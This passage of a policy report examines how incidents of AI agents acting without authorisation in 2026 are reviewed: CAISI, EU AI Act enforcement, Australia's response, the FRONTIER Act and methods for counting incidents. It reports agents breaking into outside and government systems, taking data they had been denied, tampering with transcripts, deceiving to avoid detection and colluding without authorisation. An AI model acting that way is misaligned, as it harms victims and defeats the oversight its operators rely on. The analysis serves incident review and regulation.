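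In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for AI laboratories and largely forgot the victims. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. He sells security services to potential victims, and he somewhat overstates the case, since one of the ten practices covers coordination with affected parties. But victims keep their own records, which an agent inside the developer's network may not be able to alter, and guidance on what to save would help any later review.

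CAISSI helped write the practices, which draw on its experience testing models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices also apply to CAISSI because it evaluates agents, and it receives the voluntary reports. If one of its tests went wrong, it would be reporting to itself and to the NSA.

### CAISSI's capacity and independence

CAISSI would be the obvious American partner for a shared review, but in late 2026 it was poorly equipped for one. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). At the NTSB's cost per position, that would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing. The free OpenAI credits that the METR team spent on one incident were worth about 4% of CAISSI's annual budget.

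CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI was asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, though a developer might have its own reasons to prefer a well-funded evaluator to a regulator.

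In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, also worries that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter to be decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

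Others think the move could help. A centre with little money and no permanent head is easy to ignore, and closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps funding. It might also help CAISSI get classified information from other agencies and quick answers from companies in a shared review.

Both readings are plausible, and both could be true, since CAISSI could become more influential and less independent at once. The informality is the worst part of the arrangement. If CAISSI formally reported to the White House under published rules, developers would at least know who could read their evidence, and the public would know who could edit the findings. The halt in publication is harder to defend, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone is interfering with an evaluator that publishes nothing. The halt seems to have come before the new reporting arrangement, though, so the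 White House's closer involvement may not have caused it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities a government body needs if developers are to report to it: information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. The paper names CAISI's predecessor as one of the main American candidates for this role. CAISI showed competence in the ChatGPT Agent case, but it has since lost staff. It has never had much authority, and its independence is now in doubt.

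Company-paid auditors may take over some of CAISSI's work. On 3 December, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn had already asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. Incident review may be one of the better answers, because a company can dismiss an auditor it pays, and an auditor of one company usually can't see whether its competitors have had the same failure.

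### Agreeing the terms before an incident

OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of their investigation nine days after OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then OpenAI knew a good deal about which questions would be awkward. An evaluator and a developer could instead set up a standing technical interface, meaning named staff on both sides, a secure way to pass records between them, and written terms signed before anything has gone wrong. The terms would need to cover at least:

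- which events the developer will tell the evaluator about, and how quickly;
- which records both sides will freeze, including the evaluator's own if its test was involved;
- who diagnoses the failure, and who decides whether to restrict or restart the model;
- which other officials may see the evidence, and for what purposes;
- how the two sides will record disagreements, and what they will publish.

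Separating diagnosis from decision matters because technical experts can estimate how likely a failure is to recur but have no special authority to say how much risk the public should accept. An accountable official should make that decision, and the record should show what the experts advised.

NIST has started on parts of joint review. It plans a standing group to exchange lessons and run practice exercises, and it is considering guidance on logs and on sharing evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at its May workshop warned that agents can fail faster than humans can respond, which is a reason to settle the procedure early. Kolt and colleagues propose a useful incentive to take part. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others, so a developer that stayed out would miss warnings about flaws in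 its own models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that provides for evaluators embedded in companies, would go further than a standing contact.

Such an interface might have made a difference in July. If the agreed threshold had included an agent taking control of an internal system, OpenAI would have called the evaluator on 5 July, two days before it resumed testing. The evaluator might not have understood the danger any better than OpenAI's staff, but someone outside the company could have asked whether it was safe to continue, and there would have been a record of the answer.

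The main risk is that the evaluator becomes responsible for the decisions it is consulted about. If the evaluator had told OpenAI on 6 July that it saw no problem with restarting, it would have been a poor choice to review the attack that followed. The terms could reduce this risk by limiting the evaluator to technical advice before an incident and assigning the later review to other people. A centre as small as CAISSI would have difficulty finding enough other people.

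### The channel with China

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel is also arranged in advance, but it is between rival governments, and its most realistic use is to prevent misunderstandings.

If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have seen a skilled attack of unknown origin and might well have suspected the American military. A quick message saying that a company's test had gone wrong and listing the network addresses to block could help the victim and make retaliation less likely. China could use the channel in the same way if a Chinese developer's agents attacked an American hospital.

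However, governments can use the channel to share only what they know. OpenAI did not connect its models with the attack until 20 July, a week after the last significant activity. If Chinese officials had asked during that week, American officials could have replied only that they didn't know of any such test, which would have sounded much like a denial. Faster detection and reporting within each country would make the channel more useful.

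A shared review between the two countries is much less likely. Transcripts of a serious attack could reveal how capable a model is and which weaknesses it can exploit, and neither government would want to share that with the other. The governments could still tell each other that an event was accidental, which kind of control had failed, and later whether the developer had fixed it. Each would have to take the other's word for this, since no investigator has access to developers in both countries.

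## Review by authorities that can compel evidence

A developer can refuse a government evaluator's request for evidence, but a regulator with the right statutory powers can demand documents, order access to a model and fine a company that misleads it. In 2026 the European Commission had such powers over frontier developers. Australia found that it had no power to require OpenAI to report a break-in at a government agency, and decided to create one. In the United States, state attorneys general and the FTC can demand documents under general consumer-protection law, and a bill in Congress would add powers specific to AI.

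### The EU procedure

Under the EU procedure, a company's own report can lead to the removal of its model from the market. The Commission decides at each stage whether to continue.

| Step | Legal basis | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident report | AI Act, Article 55; Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The developer reports the incident and possible corrective measures, with its own root cause analysis |
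| Request for information | Article 91 | The Commission demands documents or answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, tests the model |
| Corrective measures | Article 93 | The Commission can request that the developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines | Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

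The developer therefore writes the first account of what caused the incident. Under Commitment 9, it must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years. This helps reviewers who arrive late, although the developer may not have documented everything they want to see.

Officials can ask follow-up questions informally, and Article 91 lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" before it makes a formal request. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can face these fines even if the incident itself broke no rule.

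An evaluation under Article 92 would add the most to a post-incident review. The AI Office can order one if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, such as after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can request access to the model and its source code. If the Act covers the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the Commission could ask to run it, which METR and Redwood could not do. If a developer offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make that promise binding, which would give a body with legal power a reason to check the fix.

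But a report does not automatically trigger any of this. Articles 91 to 93 set out what the Commission may do, and no article requires it to commission an independent investigation. The AI Office can read a company's timely notice and take no further action.

### What the Commission has asked

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their first incidents before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August.

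Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened the scientific panel on 9 October. On its advice, the AI Office asked the two companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said the companies' incident reports did not give the Commission the overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked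 how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The public knows what these questions covered but has not seen the answers. In December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

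So far the Commission has been slower than the outsiders whom OpenAI invited. METR's team arrived at OpenAI eight days after the company's public admission, while the Commission asked specific questions only after about 15 weeks. Its questions were also more basic than METR's. The Commission still had to ask how many incidents had occurred, so it is far from explaining any of them.

The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico noted that this broad reading could lead to the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies. The Commission would have an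 easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, than with the unreleased model that ran most of the agents, even though reviewers have more to learn from the unreleased model.

The EU faces political pressure both to hold back and to enforce its rules. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, so formal proceedings could become a trade dispute. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have urged EU leaders to use every enforcement step up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because its most demanding rules rely on what developers declare about themselves. The second request seems more urgent for incident review, because the right to test a model is of little use to an office without enough people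 who know how to investigate one.

### The Australian case

In mid-June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After being denied some of the data, the agent entered an old Services Australia portal and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The statistics were aggregates, and the government believes the agent obtained no personal data. Accounts differ on whether it entered three or four government systems.

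OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done during training. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but the government received no formal notice until a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI sent the notice on 10 September to an address that researchers use to report security flaws and staff check once a day. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these standards.

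The government commissioned an urgent review that month. According to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, it also set up a working group to look for gaps in the law and to check whether OpenAI had broken any laws, though officials thought it probably had not. Nobody had formally reported a crime, so the federal police did not investigate, even though the government was the victim.

In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both companies said they would welcome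 a legal duty to report such breaches and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

If Kwon's account is right, better monitoring may matter more than the new reporting duty. The June intrusion went unnoticed for about eight weeks, and a reporting law could have shortened only the 30 days OpenAI then took to report it.

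Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November that the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Several of them commit it only to *consider* a change. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report by The Guardian, lists six duties for AI companies that the government will consider:

- maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and deployment;
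- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government promptly of incidents;
- allow independent assessments of models;
- publish a safety framework;
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

Albanese promised a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Infobae noted that the government's statement did not specify deadlines, penalties or what counts as a model acting out of control. According to Head Topics, companies that report in time will probably get some protection from penalties.

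Another recommendation is that officials consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. A developer could commit it by building a model that does something harmful, if the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm. The offence would give developers a strong incentive to take precautions, but it would make candid reviews harder. A root cause analysis examines whether the precautions were reasonable, so an engineer who admitted that the team should have stopped a test could be supplying evidence for a prosecution.

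The recommendations reported in the press mostly concern future law, better sharing of incident information, and closer engagement with frontier developers. None explains why an agent took data it could not get with permission, and explaining that would require OpenAI's transcripts and training records. Kwon's testimony gave Parliament an apology and a list of fixes. Press accounts mention no joint examination of the records, so the Australian case looks more like a review of law and policy than a shared review of the incident.

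### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an office, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to receive incident reports and license outside verifiers. Its definition of a critical safety incident is close to California's, but unlike California's, it does not require that stolen model weights or loss of control cause death or injury. The July attack would therefore probably have qualified, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

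The report could contain almost as little information as a Californian one. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, plus anything that later regulations add. The under secretary could not subpoena further information.

The bill's provisions on outside verification are more useful for review. They cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its risk management continuously, and give the verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems when they ask. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes this as embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, though the bill does not require anyone to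 work there permanently.

Verifiers would have several protections that METR did not have at OpenAI. They would report at least every six months, and the government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the government's version first. Each report would have to describe any material limit on access. The developer could redact the public version, but the under secretary could review redactions that officials thought too broad.

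After a critical safety incident, the under secretary could order an extra assessment. This is the closest the bill comes to a shared review, because the government would initiate it and the developer would have to open its records to the assessors. However, the assessors would mainly judge whether the company managed catastrophic risk adequately, which is not quite the same as finding out why an incident happened. The developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire.

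The bill separately requires annual audits of a wider group of developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Auditors would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, including its incident response procedure. The developer could require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, which could make a complicated incident very hard to reconstruct.

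Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The bill's main tools are civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

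This procedure would be much fairer than the one in June, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with export controls on Fable. An order would have to describe the danger and any corrective action that could remove it. The bill also bars federal officials, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration might claim different grounds.

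The threshold for an order is high, however, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal system would probably not have met that threshold alone. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

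A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. The bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. But it excludes structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

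Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action, though Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, but the new text had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

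Like the bills for an investigation board, this one lapses on 3 January unless Congress passes it. The sponsors could reintroduce it in the new Congress, where some Republicans may join Democrats in supporting AI rules. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted that Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

### What compulsion gains and costs

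Legal powers are most valuable for questions that a company would rather leave out of a review. METR's agreement did not cover why OpenAI's staff let the hacking tests continue after the alert of 27 June, or who approved their resumption on 7 July. An authority with the right powers could demand the alert, the approval and the messages sent between the two dates. The possibility of such a demand might also get voluntary investigators better terms, because a company may prefer answering broad questions from METR to facing a formal inquiry.

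However, officials have to know what to ask for. A demand for everything about the July attack would produce more than a thousand very long transcripts and over a million message-board entries, and nobody would be obliged to explain them. A narrow demand may produce only the records it names. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material, which suggests that a determined company can give an authority very little for some time.

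Compulsion can also discourage people from volunteering information. One OpenAI researcher offered METR's team a theory about how training had encouraged the agents' unauthorised collaboration, although training was outside the team's remit. A researcher speaking to an authority that could fine the company 3% of its turnover would probably have a lawyer present, who would advise answering only the questions asked.

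Fines for incorrect answers can make this worse, because early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic, for example, conceded in September that it had claimed too much in its July explanation of its models' attacks. If it had given that explanation as a formal answer to a regulator, the correction might have looked like an admission that it had misled the regulator. Next time, its lawyers might advise against offering any explanation until the company was certain, and the regulator would wait months longer for one. An authority could reduce this problem by letting companies mark an explanation as provisional and punishing them only if they knew it was false or failed to correct it.

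Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee candour. Microsoft cooperated with the Cyber Safety Review Board without a subpoena but left an inaccurate explanation of its 2023 breach on its website for months. Companies have reasons to be guarded about an embarrassing failure even when nobody can fine them. Compulsion probably makes them more guarded, but nobody has measured by how much in AI.

### Separating the reviewers from the enforcers

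A common proposal is to have one team find out what happened and another decide on punishment. American aviation works this way, with the NTSB investigating and the FAA enforcing. The new AI regimes mostly don't separate these roles. In the EU, the AI Office receives incident reports and evaluates models, and it is part of the Commission, which imposes fines. Australia's planned regulator would both evaluate and penalise.

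The FRONTIER Act divides the work among more bodies but lets them share evidence freely. State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and could sue developers for violating the reporting rules. Verifiers could refer violations of the verification rules to federal and state attorneys general. The bill sets no limit on how officials may use an incident report against the company that filed it.

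A separation that companies could trust would need rules about evidence as well as two sets of staff. One version would extend the distinction between facts and analysis in existing American law:

| Evidence | Reviewers | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, alerts, configuration and approval records | Full access | Access through their own legal demands |
| Results of reruns and other tests | Full access | Access |
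| Staff interviews, early explanations and draft findings | Full access | No access |
| Signs of continuing danger, or of deliberate destruction of records | Full access | Reviewers pass them on at once |

In the July case, the reviewers could have interviewed OpenAI's on-call staff about why they saw no need to stop the test on 27 June. The enforcers could not have read those interviews, but they could have obtained the alert and the written advice, and formally questioned the same people. If the reviewers had learned that agents still had access to someone's servers, they would have had to tell whoever could end that access.

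This arrangement has drawbacks. Two teams would need people who understand frontier models, when there are hardly enough for one, and the teams would duplicate some work. The public might also be angry if reviewers heard an admission of recklessness and could not pass it on, although enforcers with proper powers should usually be able to prove serious recklessness from the records.

Companies may also doubt that the barrier would hold, especially if both teams answer to the same official. A law that stopped the Commission from using interviews to seek fines would reassure them more than a written promise from the AI Office. A separate agency would reassure them even more, but it would take longer to create.

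An engineer who blames a manager may fear the employer more than the government, and separation does not remove that fear. The July text of the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections. Reviewers could interview staff without managers or company lawyers present, but only a law against retaliation would protect the staff afterwards.

The teams can be separated without giving up the power to compel evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas but cannot punish the conduct it investigates, and AI reviewers could work the same way. In the earlier model, limiting how interviews can be used lowers R, what a developer loses by reporting, while penalizing obstruction of reviewers raises C, what it loses by concealing. OpenAI would then have risked a fine for hiding the alert of 27 June, but not for an engineer's admission that the team had misjudged it.

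## Reviewing risk trends across incidents and companies

A review of one incident can establish why it happened but not whether such incidents are becoming more common. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Hawley cited such a trend, an accelerating number of AI-related cyber incidents, as a reason to make developers liable for damage (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

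The public record would look much the same whether Hawley is right or wrong. Agents got into outside systems without permission in January, April, May, June and July 2026. The public learned which developers were responsible only between 21 July and the end of September, largely because companies and journalists had started looking. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a sudden increase in late summer, while one by event date would show a fairly steady series. Charting by event date is better, but the last few months will always show too few incidents because nobody has yet found some of the recent ones.

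### More incidents or more reports

Suppose an authority receives 10 reports in one year and 30 in the next. Meanwhile companies get better at reporting, so the share of incidents they report rises from 20% to 50%, and the use of agents quadruples. To estimate the number of incidents, the authority divides the reports by the share reported:

- first year: 10 / 0.20 = 50 incidents;
- second year: 30 / 0.50 = 60 incidents.

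If use in the first year counts as one unit, the rate falls from 50 incidents per unit to 60 / 4 = 15. Reports have tripled and incidents have risen by a fifth, but the rate has fallen by 70%. An office that responds to incidents should plan for 60 of them, while someone who wants to know whether agents have become safer to use should look first at the rate.

The share of incidents reported is the least reliable number here, because nobody can count the incidents that companies keep to themselves or never notice. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned after the Hugging Face attack that developers may not report even the incidents they identify. It quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The next table changes only the share reported in the second year.

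| True share reported in the second year | Estimated incidents | Incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 15 |
| 30% | 100 | 25 |
| 15% | 200 | 50 |
| 10% | 300 | 75 |

If the true share was 15%, the rate has not changed. If it was 10%, the rate has risen by half, and an authority that announced a 70% fall would have been badly wrong.

Fortunately, the trend depends only on how the share changed, not on its level. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares reported in the two years,

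second rate / first rate = (30/10) × (1/4) × (s₁/s₂) = 0.75 × s₁/s₂.

The rate has therefore fallen unless the share reported dropped by a quarter or more. An authority that knows neither share can still be fairly confident that the rate fell if it has good reason to think reporting has not got much worse. It should be less confident about how far the rate fell, partly because the counts are small. Even if incidents were independent, a year with 10 reports would be consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 a year.

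Comparing two separate searches of the same records gives a rough estimate of the share of incidents each one found. Suppose a company's monitors find 40 incidents, outside researchers find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%, so their 40 are probably about 40% of a total of 100. This assumes that the two searches miss different things. Both will tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, so the real total is likely to be higher. METR's team used a similar idea at OpenAI when it traced random messages to estimate how much of the activity its transcripts covered.

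### What counts as one incident

Companies have to count incidents in the same way before anyone can combine their cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts six test runs as three incidents, because four of the runs were attacks on the same organisation. In another of the incidents, harmful software that the model had published ran on 15 real systems. A tally could reasonably record three events, six runs or well over a dozen affected systems. The Hugging Face attack was one event with about 700 agents. A shared record should keep all these figures, since a company that counts runs will look worse than one that counts events.

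Duplicate reports are hard to remove because a developer, a victim and an evaluator may each report the same event, and the victim may not know whose agent was involved. Reviewers can also merge separate events by mistake. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), a machine-written entry in a news monitor, combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases. It also classes them as a hazard rather than an incident, apparently because the underlying article was mainly about possible dangers and the need for regulation. An incident count based on that entry would therefore leave out several real break-ins.

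Even clearly separate events may not be independent evidence. All four of Anthropic's intrusions came from tests built by one partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's own summer report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". If several companies use the same badly configured tests, their incident counts will rise together. That is useful to know, but it would not show that the developers' models had independently become more dangerous.

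Categories have to separate different kinds of conduct. In 2026, OpenAI's agents interacted unexpectedly with several American government websites, and Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* points out that the incidents differed in kind. In one, agents read public information. In another, they reached public data by a route its owner had not intended, and in a third, an agent apparently tried a simple attack and failed. OpenAI now groups such behaviour under the broad heading of model misalignment. If a company widens a heading like this halfway through a series, its count will rise even if its agents behave as before.

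A severity scale should work for events that did no harm, or it will be useless for near misses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the bounds of the task to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Neither scale measures damage, so an agent that wiped a hospital's files by honest mistake would score low on both, and a pool would have to record the damage separately.

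### Measuring exposure

Companies also need a common measure of exposure, meaning how much opportunity there was for something to go wrong. Agent-hours are a better measure than the number of runs, because one run may last a minute and another more than a day. Ten agents working for one hour each count as ten agent-hours, the same as one agent working for ten hours.

The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which the model could have reached the internet, and six of them led to intrusions, or about one in 23,500. Dividing the seven runs known by September by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives a rate of about one in 69 million. But the wider search included many other kinds of records, such as training sessions and logs of subordinate agents. The first rate is much closer to the risk of running hacking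 tests with a possible internet connection, though it excludes transcripts that the first search overlooked.

Agent-hours have a similar weakness, because an hour of routine coding is less risky than an hour of hacking tests with safeguards off. The totals in the earlier example can hide a change in the mix of work. Here are the same totals, split between two kinds of work using invented numbers.

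| | First year: use, incidents | Rate | Second year: use, incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | 0.5, 48 | 96 | 0.4, 42 | 105 |
| Ordinary work | 0.5, 2 | 4 | 3.6, 18 | 5 |
| Total | 1, 50 | 50 | 4, 60 | 15 |

The overall incident rate fell by 70% even though both kinds of work became more dangerous, because all the growth was in ordinary work. Companies should therefore report agent-hours by type of task, by whether the agent had internet access and by which safeguards were on. Without this breakdown, a developer could lower its incident rate by selling more coding assistants.

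### What two companies found in their own records

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified three incidents by 24 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July. The first two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and all the information about these incidents came from Anthropic's own search. The sample is small, but it suggests that an authority relying on victims' reports would miss many quiet intrusions.

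The search also shows how easily people can read a trend into a few cases. In July Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real, and suggested that more advanced models might respond better. It called for more testing, and later reruns undermined the suggestion, as that model continued its attack in most of them. The evidence for improvement now comes from Anthropic's controlled comparisons, in which newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 in the same simulated situation. Controlled tests are generally better than incident counts for comparing models, because researchers decide which situations each model faces and how often.

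Anthropic's wider search found nothing else as severe, which is reassuring about the worst cases, but it does not show how many less severe cases there were. The company says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If those criteria stay fixed, the publications could be used to track trends over time.

OpenAI's review is less complete. On 25 September the company disclosed that its agents had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites, as well as census data. It found no sign that they had entered accounts or changed anything at the commission. Most of the activity it had examined so far was routine research, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with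 US government websites* that OpenAI was still notifying organisations, but that the company said a notification does not mean there was a security incident. Counting notifications would therefore overstate the number of incidents, while counting only confirmed break-ins would miss failed attacks.

Nine days earlier, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six examples from training and testing. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au accesat site-uri ale guvernului american* relays the company's warning that individual examples do not show how common the problems are. The warning is correct, but only OpenAI could say how common they are. It would need to publish how many transcripts it searched, what the search could detect and how many cases of each type it found.

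Transluce, an independent research lab, provided a partial check. Using data from the open web, it found what appeared to be an OpenAI agent's failed attack on an Education Department website, and further activity aimed at other federal and state agencies. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of this to OpenAI. Its list could in principle be the second search in the estimate described earlier, but an outsider sees only what agents leave on public sites, so the two lists differ in what they cover. Someone also has to attribute the events before the lists can be compared.

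### METR's 44 incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the closest thing so far to a cross-company review. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and non-public information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could withhold their own confidential information.

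The 44 incidents that METR collected for the report come from three sources:

- 18 are from METR's own tests of the companies' models;
- 24 are from public documents, 21 of them Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) and three an OpenAI blog post;
- two are from participating companies, which shared them anonymously.

METR's list of incidents is not a random sample, and METR does not claim that it is. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating and picked out the most interesting in a quick review. For the public cases, it used an AI agent to search and kept those with enough detail. Ranking companies by this list would make Anthropic's models look by far the worst behaved, but the more obvious explanation is that Anthropic had published the most about its models. METR also warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies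 did not report or did not catch.

The list is better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent on the list had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. The tampering with transcripts in the July attack was therefore new to the record, and a new kind of behaviour is important even when its rate is unknown. Earlier tampering may have gone undetected, though.

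METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its severity tier, and seven of the incidents involved that same model. A model may grade its own behavior leniently, as METR later suspected of the OpenAI model it used in the Hugging Face investigation. Changing the grader could also shift the scores in a series that runs over several years. METR could have each new grader rescore some old cases to show how much of an apparent trend came from the new grader.

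The pilot also had weak participation rules, since any company could have left silently before it approved the release of its information. METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. That could provide a second point for comparison, but only if the same companies take part on the same terms. If the company with the worst record silently dropped out, the industry would appear to improve.

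### Public databases

Public databases cover many more cases, but journalists and volunteers decide what gets into them. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, not all of which had happened in those months. A quarterly chart of new entries would therefore partly measure how fast the editors were working. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) argue in *Message Incoming* that databases built on media reports probably contain a small fraction of all incidents, and that they suit public accountability better than government analysis.

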